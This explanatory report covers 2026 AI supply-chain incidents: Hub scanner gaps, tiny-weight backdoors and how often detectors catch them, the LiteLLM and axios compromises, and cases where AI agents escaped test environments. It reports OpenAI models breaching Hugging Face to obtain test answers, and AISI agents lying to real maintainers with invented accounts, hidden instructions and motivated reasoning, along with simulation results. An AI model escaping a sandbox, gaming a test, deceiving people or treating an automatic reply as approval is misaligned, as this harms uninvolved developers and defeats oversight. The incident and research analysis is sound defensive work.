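Missing a malicious file is the more serious failure. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on the Hub containing malicious code that the pickle scanner had not flagged. Hugging Face removed them within a day and improved the scanner. Later that year JFrog found three serious flaws in Picklescan, the open-source tool behind that scan, each of which could have let a harmful file pass as clean. Picklescan's developers fixed them before JFrog published its findings. Cloudsmith, which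 hosts software packages for companies, cites Picklescan's vulnerabilities as a reason to have more than one scanner available.

The fake Privacy Filter repository topped the trending list in 2026, when all these layers were in place. HiddenLayer does not report which badges the file had, so it is unclear whether the scanners missed it or flagged it and the repository reached the top anyway.

Hugging Face says its pickle scan is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final judgement to the user. It also suggests relying on changes signed with the publisher's private key, but notes that a signature shows only where a file came from, not whether it is safe.

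### The July 2026 breach

All these signals also depend on the security of Hugging Face's own machines. An intruder who altered the stored files would not need a convincing name or a good reputation, because the altered model would appear under its real publisher's account.

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure. The intrusion began when a malicious dataset ran code on a machine Hugging Face used to process datasets. The company did not yet know who was responsible.

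Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The models escaped the isolated test environment and reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and obtained solutions from its production database. OpenAI found no sign of a wider aim than doing well on the test. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports about 17,600 recovered actions in the campaign over roughly four and a half days.

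The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by Hugging Face's services. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small applications hosted on the Hub. It also found its published packages and container images clean. At the time, it was still working out whether the breach had affected customers' data. The finding about public files is reassuring, especially since the agents were after answers and had no apparent reason to change anyone's model, but an intruder who wanted to alter models might have used the same access differently.

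Hugging Face closed the routes the dataset had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened its controls on what may run on its clusters. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, because the agents had spread through its systems over a weekend. It published a fuller report at the end of July, 23 pages long according to Fortune (2026).

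OpenAI shut down the prototype and put strict controls on its research systems, accepting that this would slow research. Its later technical report describes further plans, including regular automated security tests and closer monitoring of its models' reasoning.

### What a scan cannot show about the weights

A model could come from the right account, use safetensors, need no code of its own, pass every scan and still misbehave. Microsoft (2026) distinguishes malware in a model's files from "model poisoning", in which the model itself has learned to do something harmful when a certain trigger appears. The Hub's scanners look for malware, but a poisoned model contains only numbers, with no harmful code to find. It also behaves normally almost all the time.

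In 2023 Mithril Security altered an open model so that it stated a chosen falsehood, uploaded it to Hugging Face and showed that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks. Such tampering has more serious consequences now that people connect models to tools, because an altered model may run commands with access to its user's passwords as well as give false answers.

In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) showed in November how small such a change can be. They altered fewer than ten of the thousands of units in one layer of a model, without retraining it. The smallest model they tested then produced the attacker's chosen command in at least 98.8% of test cases containing the trigger and in none without it. The method was less reliable on a larger model, succeeding in 51% to about 84% of cases, depending on how many examples the researchers had used.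 That model still scored close to the original on tests of mathematics and command-line work, so benchmark results would have given little reason for suspicion. An AI agent, Claude Code, came up with the method's central idea in February 2026.

The alteration left traces that a detector built by an AI agent could often find. In a test, the detector flagged 91.4% of the altered models without a clean copy for comparison, but it also wrongly flagged 9.7% of the others. This makes it quite useful to a company checking one important model, but much less useful to a hub. If one model in 10,000 had such an alteration, a scan of a million models would catch about 91 of the 100 altered ones and raise about 97,000 false alarms. The detector also had an advantage because its makers already knew the alteration method.

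Comparing an upload with the original weights is more reliable, because legitimate adaptation usually changes many weights a little, whereas this kind of tampering changes a few by a lot. Zeng and colleagues advise model hubs to compare each upload with the model its publisher claims to have started from, and to show the upload's origin and audit status before anyone downloads it. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, accepts that even this approach has limits, saying that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*).

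Other ways of hiding a backdoor may not leave that pattern. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (*Kerkoporta*, 2026) trained hidden behaviour into coding agents through fine-tuning, which honest publishers also use to adapt models. The changes would presumably be spread widely, as in any fine-tuned model, so comparing the model with the original would reveal that it had changed but not whether the change was harmful. The attack worked in up to 96.2% of tests. Some of the altered models scored higher than the clean version on standard benchmarks, which would give people a reason to choose them.

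This attack takes more effort because the first stage of training damaged the models' coding ability, and the researchers needed a second stage to restore it. They expect the effort to fall as tools improve. They also point out that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded model is free of backdoors. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn about poisoned datasets as well as poisoned models. A company that avoids downloaded models may therefore still be exposed if it trains its own on data from strangers.

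Microsoft has not seen attackers use the method that Zeng and colleagues describe, according to Pogorelec. An attacker would need a way to change a model's weights, but on the Hub they need only an account to upload an altered copy and a reason for people to prefer it. An employee or intruder with access to a company's stored models could also alter one that never appears on a hub.

Zeng and colleagues' most dependable advice for users is to keep passwords and production systems out of an agent's reach unless it needs them, record what it does, and require a person's approval before it takes a consequential action. These limits work even when every scan and other check on the model has missed a backdoor, because a hidden command can use only the access the agent already has.

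## Stolen publishing rights at LiteLLM and PyTorch Lightning

LiteLLM passes requests from other programs to language models, so it can't work without a key for each provider it calls. Attackers published harmful versions of it twice in 2026. In March, they used stolen publishing credentials to upload two versions directly to PyPI. In October, an attacker with stolen GitHub tokens made the project's own release pipeline build, sign and publish a third.

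### A gateway that holds many keys

Language model providers accept requests in different formats, so a program written for one provider usually needs changes to work with another. LiteLLM translates between these formats. According to its documentation, a program can use LiteLLM to call more than 100 models in OpenAI's format and get every reply in the same form. LiteLLM can also retry a failed request or send it to another deployment.

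Some developers use LiteLLM as a library in their own programs. Others run it as a gateway, a server that sits between a company's programs and the model providers and manages each team's keys and spending. The gateway keeps the providers' keys in one database. The Korean forum post *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) points out that an intruder who gets into that server can therefore take the keys to every account it uses, from OpenAI and Anthropic to Amazon's cloud.

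A gateway can also leak keys by accident. In a report on an incident of 18 March 2026, LiteLLM described a fault that could copy users' keys in plain text into its spending logs, where administrators could read them.

LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Some people install it without choosing it, because agent frameworks and other tools include it as a dependency.

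### How a security scanner exposed the publishing credentials

Trivy is an open-source tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities. On 19 March 2026, a group called TeamPCP misused one of the Trivy project's automated accounts to publish a harmful version, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. The group also redirected 75 of the 76 version labels of the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's CI, so projects that requested one of those labels received the attackers' code even though their own settings had not changed.

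LiteLLM's CI ran the Trivy scanner without specifying an exact version. In *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the heads of the company behind LiteLLM name two other weaknesses. All the CI steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and to the registries that hold LiteLLM's Docker images. The tampered scanner could therefore read publishing credentials it did not need.

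The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. Both versions stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers had bypassed the official release process and the project's public source contained no malicious code, so people who installed LiteLLM from that source were safe. Because the attackers needed only publishing rights, no reviewer had a chance to reject their code.

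PyPI attributes the harmful releases of LiteLLM and another package, telnyx, to an API token exposed through Trivy. LiteLLM had first suspected that someone had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. PyPI's engineers describe a cycle in which malware collects publishing credentials from developers' machines and the attackers use them to infect more packages.

Trend Micro, a security company, found that the campaign spread through five services, including PyPI, npm and Docker Hub, and did not specifically target AI infrastructure. LiteLLM was just one of the projects that used Trivy, but its users' keys made it unusually valuable to the attackers.

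### An accidental crash and a flood of comments

A bug in the malware helped expose the attack. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that a developer named McMahon found that his machine had run out of memory and stopped responding shortly after Python started. He traced the problem to the LiteLLM package he had just installed, where the bug was making the harmful code launch copies of itself without end. McMahon published his findings, and they reached Reddit and Hacker News within the hour.

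Andres Freund had also found the xz backdoor because it made his machine behave oddly. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* argues that, without the bug, nobody would have noticed and the attackers would still be collecting secrets. That seems too strong, because many security firms scan new PyPI packages. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* reports that the company's automated tools blocked both versions within seconds, though Sonatype sells such tools and had a reason to advertise its success. One of these firms would probably have raised the alarm before long, so the crash most likely led to discovery hours or days sooner.

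Someone then flooded the GitHub thread about the attack with comments. An anonymous web page, *SUPPLY CHAIN ATTACK — TEAMPCP CAMPAIGN*, counts 88 comments from 73 accounts in 102 seconds and calls the accounts "suppression bots". This is a weak source, but real users seldom post almost one comment a second. If the attackers were behind it, they used false identities to make a real warning harder to find. At xz, the Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens identities are suspected of having been used to make a complaint look more widely shared than it was.

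The flood had little chance of working because McMahon's findings were already spreading on other sites, and PyPI has a separate button for reporting malware, which 13 users pressed. The next day, Schaumann (2026) sent the warning and the official advisory to the oss-security mailing list in a post titled *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*.

### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

Estimates of how long the two versions were available differ. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, and Sonatype says at least two hours. PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes, with the first report arriving after 1 hour and 19 minutes and the quarantine following 1 hour and 13 minutes later. PyPI's figure is the most reliable, because PyPI runs the registry and quarantined the package.

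The difference matters to anyone checking whether the attack affected them. LiteLLM published user-contributed scripts that search a company's CI records for the bad versions. By default, the GitHub script covered only jobs that had started by 12:44 UTC. By PyPI's figures, the quarantine came at about 13:11, so the script could have missed nearly half an hour of installs. LiteLLM's written advice was to check everything up to 16:00, which was safer.

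PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions, or roughly 780 a minute. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 downloads a minute, so PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of installs fetched whatever version was newest. The rest presumably specified an older version and were safe. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were also safe, because the image specifies the exact version of each dependency.

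Nobody knew at first which organisations had lost credentials. On 11 August the security company CloudSEK published an estimate based on stolen data that the attackers had left exposed. *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (paddo, 2026) reports CloudSEK's totals as more than 2,500 organisations and around 434,000 build pipelines, and presents them as the damage from the LiteLLM attack. The pipeline total is more than three times the number of downloads. One download can serve several pipelines, but the totals probably include many victims of the wider Trivy campaign who never installed LiteLLM.

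Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.

### What LiteLLM changed after March

The company paused its releases, replaced its credentials and brought in Mandiant, Google's incident response firm. It also compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the source code they were supposed to come from, and found them all clean. Releases resumed on 30 March with version 1.83.0, which came from a rebuilt pipeline. The main changes were these:

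- The company divided its CI into isolated environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing, so that a scanner could no longer read publishing credentials.
- LiteLLM adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers. The pipeline now received a short-lived token for each release, and there was no permanent token to steal.
- It fixed the exact versions of the GitHub components in its CI and planned a cooling-off period before adopting new versions of other packages.
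- It deleted about 6,000 open branches, which are parallel copies of the code within a repository, because attackers can misuse old ones.
- From version 1.83.0 it signed its Docker images, so that users could check that an image came from the project.
- Veria Labs, an outside security team, audited the gateway, and a new bug bounty programme paid researchers for reporting flaws.

The last of these measures uncovered security flaws. According to LiteLLM, one critical flaw let an attacker get past the gateway's login check, but only in installations that had turned on an option that is off by default. A researcher in the bounty programme found another flaw, in the code that checks users' keys.

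These were sensible responses. Without a permanent PyPI token, a thief could no longer upload a package from their own computer the way the March attackers had. But the right to publish now depended almost entirely on GitHub, which supplied the pipeline's instructions.

Mozilla.ai, which makes the competing gateway any-llm, uses the same arrangement. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) says this means a compromised developer account "cannot be used to publish a malicious package". That is true only of accounts that can't change or start the pipeline, and LiteLLM found out in October that other accounts can do both.

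### The key that nobody revoked

The second attack began with a mistake on 27 May 2026, when someone committed a settings file to one of the company's public repositories. The file contained the master key to a running copy of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool that let AI agents open pull requests. The company noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and identified the exposed keys as needing revocation, but failed to revoke the master key. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), the company's root-cause account, traces everything that followed to that key.

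The platform needed a GitHub token to open pull requests. A separate account with narrow permissions would have been enough, but the company had used a token belonging to the owner of its GitHub organisation. On 10 October an attacker got into the platform with the old master key and took the token, which gave them the owner's power over every LiteLLM repository. Two-factor login did not prevent this because GitHub issues this kind of token after the owner has passed the second check, and does not repeat that check before sensitive actions.

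The attacker then added code to branches of internal repositories to start automated jobs that copied secrets from the CI system, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer privileges. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) reports that the jobs ran 11 days before the harmful release. The company discovered the intrusion only after that release.

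With several identities, the attacker could make a change look like an ordinary proposal that a colleague had approved. They first proposed changing the repository that handles releases so that it would fetch its package from a malicious source. Very few people could approve changes there, and when the attacker could not get approval, they used the owner's token to switch off the restriction and pushed the change themselves.

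As a further safeguard, an authorised engineer normally starts a release and a special account that works only from a physical device in the office approves it. The company had relaxed this rule that same week so it could release more often, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

At about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, the pipeline published version 1.107.0 to PyPI and to the registries that hold the project's Docker images. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00 and had the PyPI release frozen by 13:23. The images stayed available until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people with registry access. The security company Socket published its public warning, *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026), while the images were still available.

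The attack reached users of the official Docker image, who had escaped the first attack in March because the image did not include the bad package. This time the pipeline built the harmful code into the image itself. The attackers' version also appeared under general labels such as "latest", which many users request instead of a version number.

Wiz, a Google-owned cloud security company, counted about 49,000 downloads of the package, according to Martin. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals do this to run models at the victims' expense. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach, and the attacker remained unidentified.

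### Which controls held and which failed

The limit on who could approve changes to the release repository stopped an attacker with two engineers' tokens while it was in force, and it forced them to act conspicuously. However, it could not stop the organisation's owner, so it could not stop someone with the owner's token either.

The changes made after March probably also limited the attacker's options. There was no permanent PyPI token to steal, so the attacker had to alter and run the release pipeline, which took more steps and left more traces. No one noticed those traces during the 11 days before the release. Enterprise customers who received LiteLLM through its separate private release were not affected.

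Relaxing the office-device rule may not have changed the outcome, although it looks like the worst decision. Jensen and Wang argue that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove the rule anyway. They think the attacker used the engineers' tokens because this looked more normal in the logs. The first claim is plausible for any rule an owner can change in GitHub's settings. A device check that the owner could not switch off from GitHub would have been a much better defence.

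The approval rule also depended on a different person controlling each of the two accounts. Stawinski and Khan had pointed out this weakness at PyTorch without testing it. The LiteLLM attacker exploited it by using the accounts of two real engineers without their consent.

The easiest chance to stop the attack came in May, when the company could have revoked the master key. It had already identified the key as needing revocation, and revoking it would have blocked this route completely. Even with the key still working, a token with narrower permissions would have let the attacker do much less.

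The company took two days to work this out. On the day of the attack, it believed that the tokens had come from the logs of an internal LiteLLM server exposed to the internet, as the Korean forum post reported at the time. LiteLLM later marked its early explanations as partly wrong but left them online.

### A valid signature on a malicious release

According to LiteLLM's summary, its release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The signature was genuine, so a user who checked the image against LiteLLM's published key would have correctly confirmed that it came from LiteLLM.

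A signature identifies who signed a file but doesn't show that the signer knew what was in it. In March, the attackers uploaded their packages from outside the official process, so signatures or attestations could have exposed the fraud. PyPI recommends attestations because they let users notice a release that did not come from a project's usual workflow. The harmful release in October did come from the usual workflow, after someone had changed what the workflow built.

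LiteLLM says it has signed its releases without a stored key since 15 November. The signing service checks the pipeline's identity and issues a certificate that expires within minutes. A thief can no longer copy a signing key and use it elsewhere, but an attacker who can send commands to the pipeline, as this one could, would still get a valid signature.

The xz backdoor had already shown the same weakness with a human signer, because Jia Tan's signatures on the harmful archives were genuine too.

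### What the company did after October

LiteLLM first locked its public registries and removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account that it was confident the attacker had not touched. It then assumed that the attacker had copied every password and token in the company. Jensen and Wang say it is revoking all of them, including those the investigation gave no reason to suspect. That is a lot of work, but the attack had started with a key that the company knew was exposed but had left active. On 23 October, LiteLLM replaced the key used to sign its Docker images.

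Four days later the company announced a further measure that had little to do with the cause of the attack. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) argue in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* that attackers can now use AI agents to study a public security fix and work out how to exploit the flaw before users have upgraded. LiteLLM therefore planned to send fixes for the most severe flaws to organisations through a private registry before publishing them for everyone.

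The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Large distributors already get early notice of some serious flaws, as Debian did with xz. But people without access to the private registry will remain exposed for longer, and an attacker who obtains an early fix will know about a flaw that most users can't yet repair. Someone will also have the right to publish LiteLLM to the private registry, so the company will have to protect it as carefully as the public ones.

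### PyTorch Lightning and the Mistral client

Between the two attacks on LiteLLM, attackers used stolen publishing rights to release harmful versions of PyTorch Lightning, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, on PyPI on 30 April 2026. The package organises the code that trains a model, so that researchers don't have to write the same routine steps for every project. Detection took about 18 minutes and removal about 42, much less than for LiteLLM in March.

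Removing a harmful release quickly limits the number of victims but doesn't protect those who have already installed it. Automated jobs that install the newest version on every run can pick it up within seconds. Removal also doesn't close the route the attackers used to get publishing rights. The two attacks on LiteLLM had quite different causes, so neither reliably shows what went wrong at PyTorch Lightning.

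Less than two weeks later, attackers published a harmful version, 2.4.6, of the Python client that programs use to call the models of the French company Mistral AI. On 11 May 2026 the security company Aikido discovered the campaign behind it, which had published harmful versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including Mistral's client.

LiteLLM escaped that attack because, according to LiteLLM, it does not install Mistral's client and instead sends requests directly to Mistral's servers, as it does for every other provider. A gateway that used each provider's own client would have depended on the publishing security of dozens of companies. Writing its own connections gives LiteLLM more code to maintain, but reduces the number of outsiders whose stolen credentials could harm its users.

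### A maintainer deceived in a meeting

Neither attack on LiteLLM required lying to a maintainer. The clearest public example from 2026 of an attacker doing so is the attack on axios, a JavaScript library that many websites and programs use to send requests over the internet. Two harmful versions of axios appeared on npm at the end of March, a week after the first LiteLLM attack.

Jason Saayman, the maintainer whose account published them, said the attackers posed as the founder of a real company, invited him to a convincing Slack workspace in the company's name and arranged a video meeting. During the meeting, they led him to believe that something on his computer was out of date, and he installed what seemed to be the missing software. It gave the attackers control of the computer, and they used his access to publish.

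Google's threat intelligence group attributes the attack to a financially motivated group that it calls UNC1069 and links to North Korea, because the attack's tools and servers resemble ones UNC1069 had used before. Microsoft also blames a North Korean group, which it calls Sapphire Sleet. Both companies see a great deal of malicious activity, and their agreement makes the attribution much stronger than anything known about who was behind Jia Tan, though outsiders can check only part of the evidence.

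Jia Tan needed more than a year of useful work to become a maintainer of xz, whereas the people who deceived Saayman never worked on axios or asked for a role in it. They took over a legitimate maintainer's rights, so a stricter procedure for promoting maintainers would not have stopped them. Two-factor login also offers limited protection against this kind of attack, because an intruder who controls a maintainer's computer can often use accounts that are already logged in.

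## AI agents as contributors to open-source projects

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project by inventing two contributors and having one vouch for the other's work. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had given the agent a security exercise and internet access. In September AISI reported that a newer model had attempted similar attacks in simulations, sometimes after making useful contributions to win the maintainer's trust.

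### How a security exercise reached a real project

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026) describes 122 runs by seven models, which compared a new range with an older one. AISI had switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks so that it could measure the most each model could do. It had also left internet access open so that the agents could download tools.

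One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, searched GitHub for another way into the simulated network and chose myNetwork, a small project whose developer had no connection with the exercise. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the developer's email address used a domain the agent had already seen in the test environment's records. The agent wrongly concluded that tampering with the project would give it control of a machine in the simulated network.

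An AI agent submitted harmful code in a pull request that it described as a crash fix. It also emailed two developers under invented names. It hid instructions for the myNetwork developer's AI coding assistant in a bug report it posted on another of that developer's projects.

### How a student and the maintainer stopped it

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, read the pull request and warned publicly that it contained malware. The agent denied this, altered the code and later said the harmful part was left over from private testing. It then commented from a second account, posing as a myNetwork user who had reviewed the change and found it helpful.

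Demir told Reuters that he had not realised he was arguing with an AI agent, and that the two accounts' replies made him doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it and confirmed he had been right. The maintainer came to the same view and closed the pull request for security reasons.

The isolated environment proved necessary. Willison (2026) describes a diagram from AISI's technical report showing that the agent briefly had access to the sandbox of a suspicious user who tested its code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but concluded that in several cases the margin had been narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

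The second account served much the same purpose as the suspected sock puppets at xz. But this agent was trying to get code merged, not to gain authority over the project, so anyone could check the code. Demir defeated the deception by going back to the code instead of counting opinions, and he didn't have to work out who was behind either account.

The attack was also much faster. The diagram covers about a day and a half, while the complaints to Collin lasted more than two months. A maintainer who takes a weekend off could miss an entire episode like this. That is harmless if nobody else can merge, but less so in a project with many tired reviewers.

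The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. No monitoring was in place to catch an agent's actions in real time, and AISI found out on 28 July, when its security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. It stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

### What the counts can support

AISI counted 19 actions outside the limits of the exercise, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

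AISI reviewed the full set of runs, not just the one that had raised concern, so these figures are a good record of what happened. They are still a poor basis for estimating how often agents behave this way. Most of the actions came from a single sustained line of activity, so the total of 19 depends partly on how AISI divided that activity into separate actions.

The ten runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. Some of these runs might have stayed within the rules if the earlier ones had left nothing behind for them to use.

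The other five models took no unsanctioned actions, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. A model that broke the rules in one run out of ten would still have a 39% chance of completing nine runs without breaking them. Their clean record is therefore weak evidence about how any one of them behaves.

The conditions were also unusual. Besides the open internet and the missing filters, some agents on the new range received the instructions for the old one, which led them to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but says this can't be the whole explanation, because an agent sometimes behaved this way with the correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not thought that necessary for models trained to behave well.

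Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open connection and the disabled filters. This is a fair criticism of AISI's precautions, but it only explains how the agent could reach myNetwork, not why the agent lied to the people there.

Some evidence suggests that serious cases are rare outside security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many kinds of tests. The search found four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outsiders' systems, and no others as severe. All four happened in security exercises from one outside partner, where a configuration mistake connected the model to the internet. They are separate from the AISI incident. The search mainly covered Anthropic's own testing and training, so it can't show what customers' agents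 do on GitHub.

### Whether the agent thought the maintainer was real

At first AISI could not say whether the agent understood it was dealing with real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real". The agent still seems to have treated the developers as characters in the exercise.

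AISI and Anthropic each published a follow-up on 23 October. In AISI's, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the moment just before the agent submitted its harmful change. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the agent's summary, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

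With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it went on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. The researchers counted preparations as well as completed attacks, so not all of these runs would have ended in a harmful submission.

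Mythos 5's most common reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated included a Claude settings file in the repository, a developer profile that mentioned AI tools, and the developer's openness to contributions. Many honest projects fit that description. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue.

AISI calls this "motivated reasoning" and suspects that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task. The pattern is well documented, but the cause is less certain because AISI lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. The experiment also suggests that a maintainer would gain little by telling such an agent that he is real, since Mythos 5 could correctly say whether he was real and still proceed.

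*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic also considers the behaviour severe. AISI and Anthropic shared their findings while they worked, and both have a stake in how people see the incident, so an outside review would be valuable. AISI planned one with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and analyses incidents, and has been arranging access to the transcripts. AISI had announced no outcome on its blog by mid-November.

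### Useful contributions before harmful ones

AISI next tested GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, before its public release. This time no agent could reach a real project. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), other language models simulated the internet, GitHub and the maintainers, responding realistically to everything the agent did.

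The researchers ran 100 scenarios five times each. Each scenario was a difficult security challenge with a specified target. Most began with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed. The summary suggested next steps but did not mention attacking an open-source project. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, and OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks were off.

In a typical severe case, the agent noticed that a component of the target's software had a name identical or similar to that of a public project. It researched the project's maintainer, wrote harmful code and tested it. It then created a false identity and asked the maintainer to merge its change. Sometimes it submitted harmless, useful changes first. It also used false accounts to dispute security reviews that had correctly identified the problem, much as Mythos 5 had disputed Demir's review.

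The useful contributions are the closest parallel to Jia Tan's approach. Jia Tan submitted patches for months, while the simulated exchange lasted at most 200 turns, and a real maintainer might well have found this hurried version suspicious. But sustained patience is hard mainly for people. An agent with weeks to spend could make many more good contributions with little effort from whoever ran it, and a long record of useful work would then be weaker evidence of commitment than it was when Collin relied on it.

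GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver harmful code in 29% of all runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI had tested on fewer scenarios. Many runs ended before that stage because the agent failed to set up an account, so longer runs might have produced higher rates. These percentages count all attempts to deliver harmful code, whether or not the agent tried to build trust first.

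Clear instructions greatly reduced unsanctioned attacks in AISI's tests. AISI took the ten scenarios that had most often led to trouble and added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Unsanctioned attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. An earlier round of AISI's tests, which OpenAI included in its own documentation for the model, showed a similar effect. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding reports the results as 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not address internet access and 2 of 500 when they prohibited it.

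But the person who runs the agent writes those instructions, and the maintainer never sees them. Gooding similarly argues that the operator benefits from an agent that shows initiative, while an unrelated maintainer has to notice when that initiative turns into an attack.

Asking for permission was not much of a safeguard either. In the ten hardest scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked its operator to approve a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received the same automatic reply to proceed using its best judgement. It treated this reply as approval in 44% of runs, including some in which it had already noted that the message was probably automatic.

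### How far to trust the simulations

OpenAI's own results are more favourable. According to Gooding, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. In another simulation, based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and its predecessor received 73. These results don't contradict AISI's, because the tests were different. GPT-6 Astra may behave better in ordinary work and worse on a nearly hopeless security task with apparent internet access. A maintainer can't tell which kind of task an agent was doing when it came to the project.

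A bigger problem is that GPT-6 Astra often recognised the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs. An agent that thinks no real people are involved might do things it would not do to a real maintainer, so the 29% figure could be too high. AISI replies that a model can be wrong in believing it is in a simulation, as it was in July, and that the attacks broke the rules of the exercise in any case. These points justify taking the result seriously, but not treating it as a forecast of behaviour on GitHub. OpenAI's filters would probably also have blocked much of the behaviour.

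Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on the same 100 scenarios. Their figures for the two OpenAI models that attacked are slightly higher than those in the first report.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
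| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but the two results mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have carried it out. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that the attack was out of bounds.

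The newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. AISI can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising tests. Real projects have no test to recognise, so only better behaviour would protect their maintainers.

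These agents chose their victims by looking for public code that seemed connected to the system they were trying to enter. A machine learning library such as PyTorch or vLLM runs on many systems, so it would often look like a promising route. It has more reviewers than myNetwork, but the small packages it depends on may not.

### Disclosure, newcomer limits and vouching

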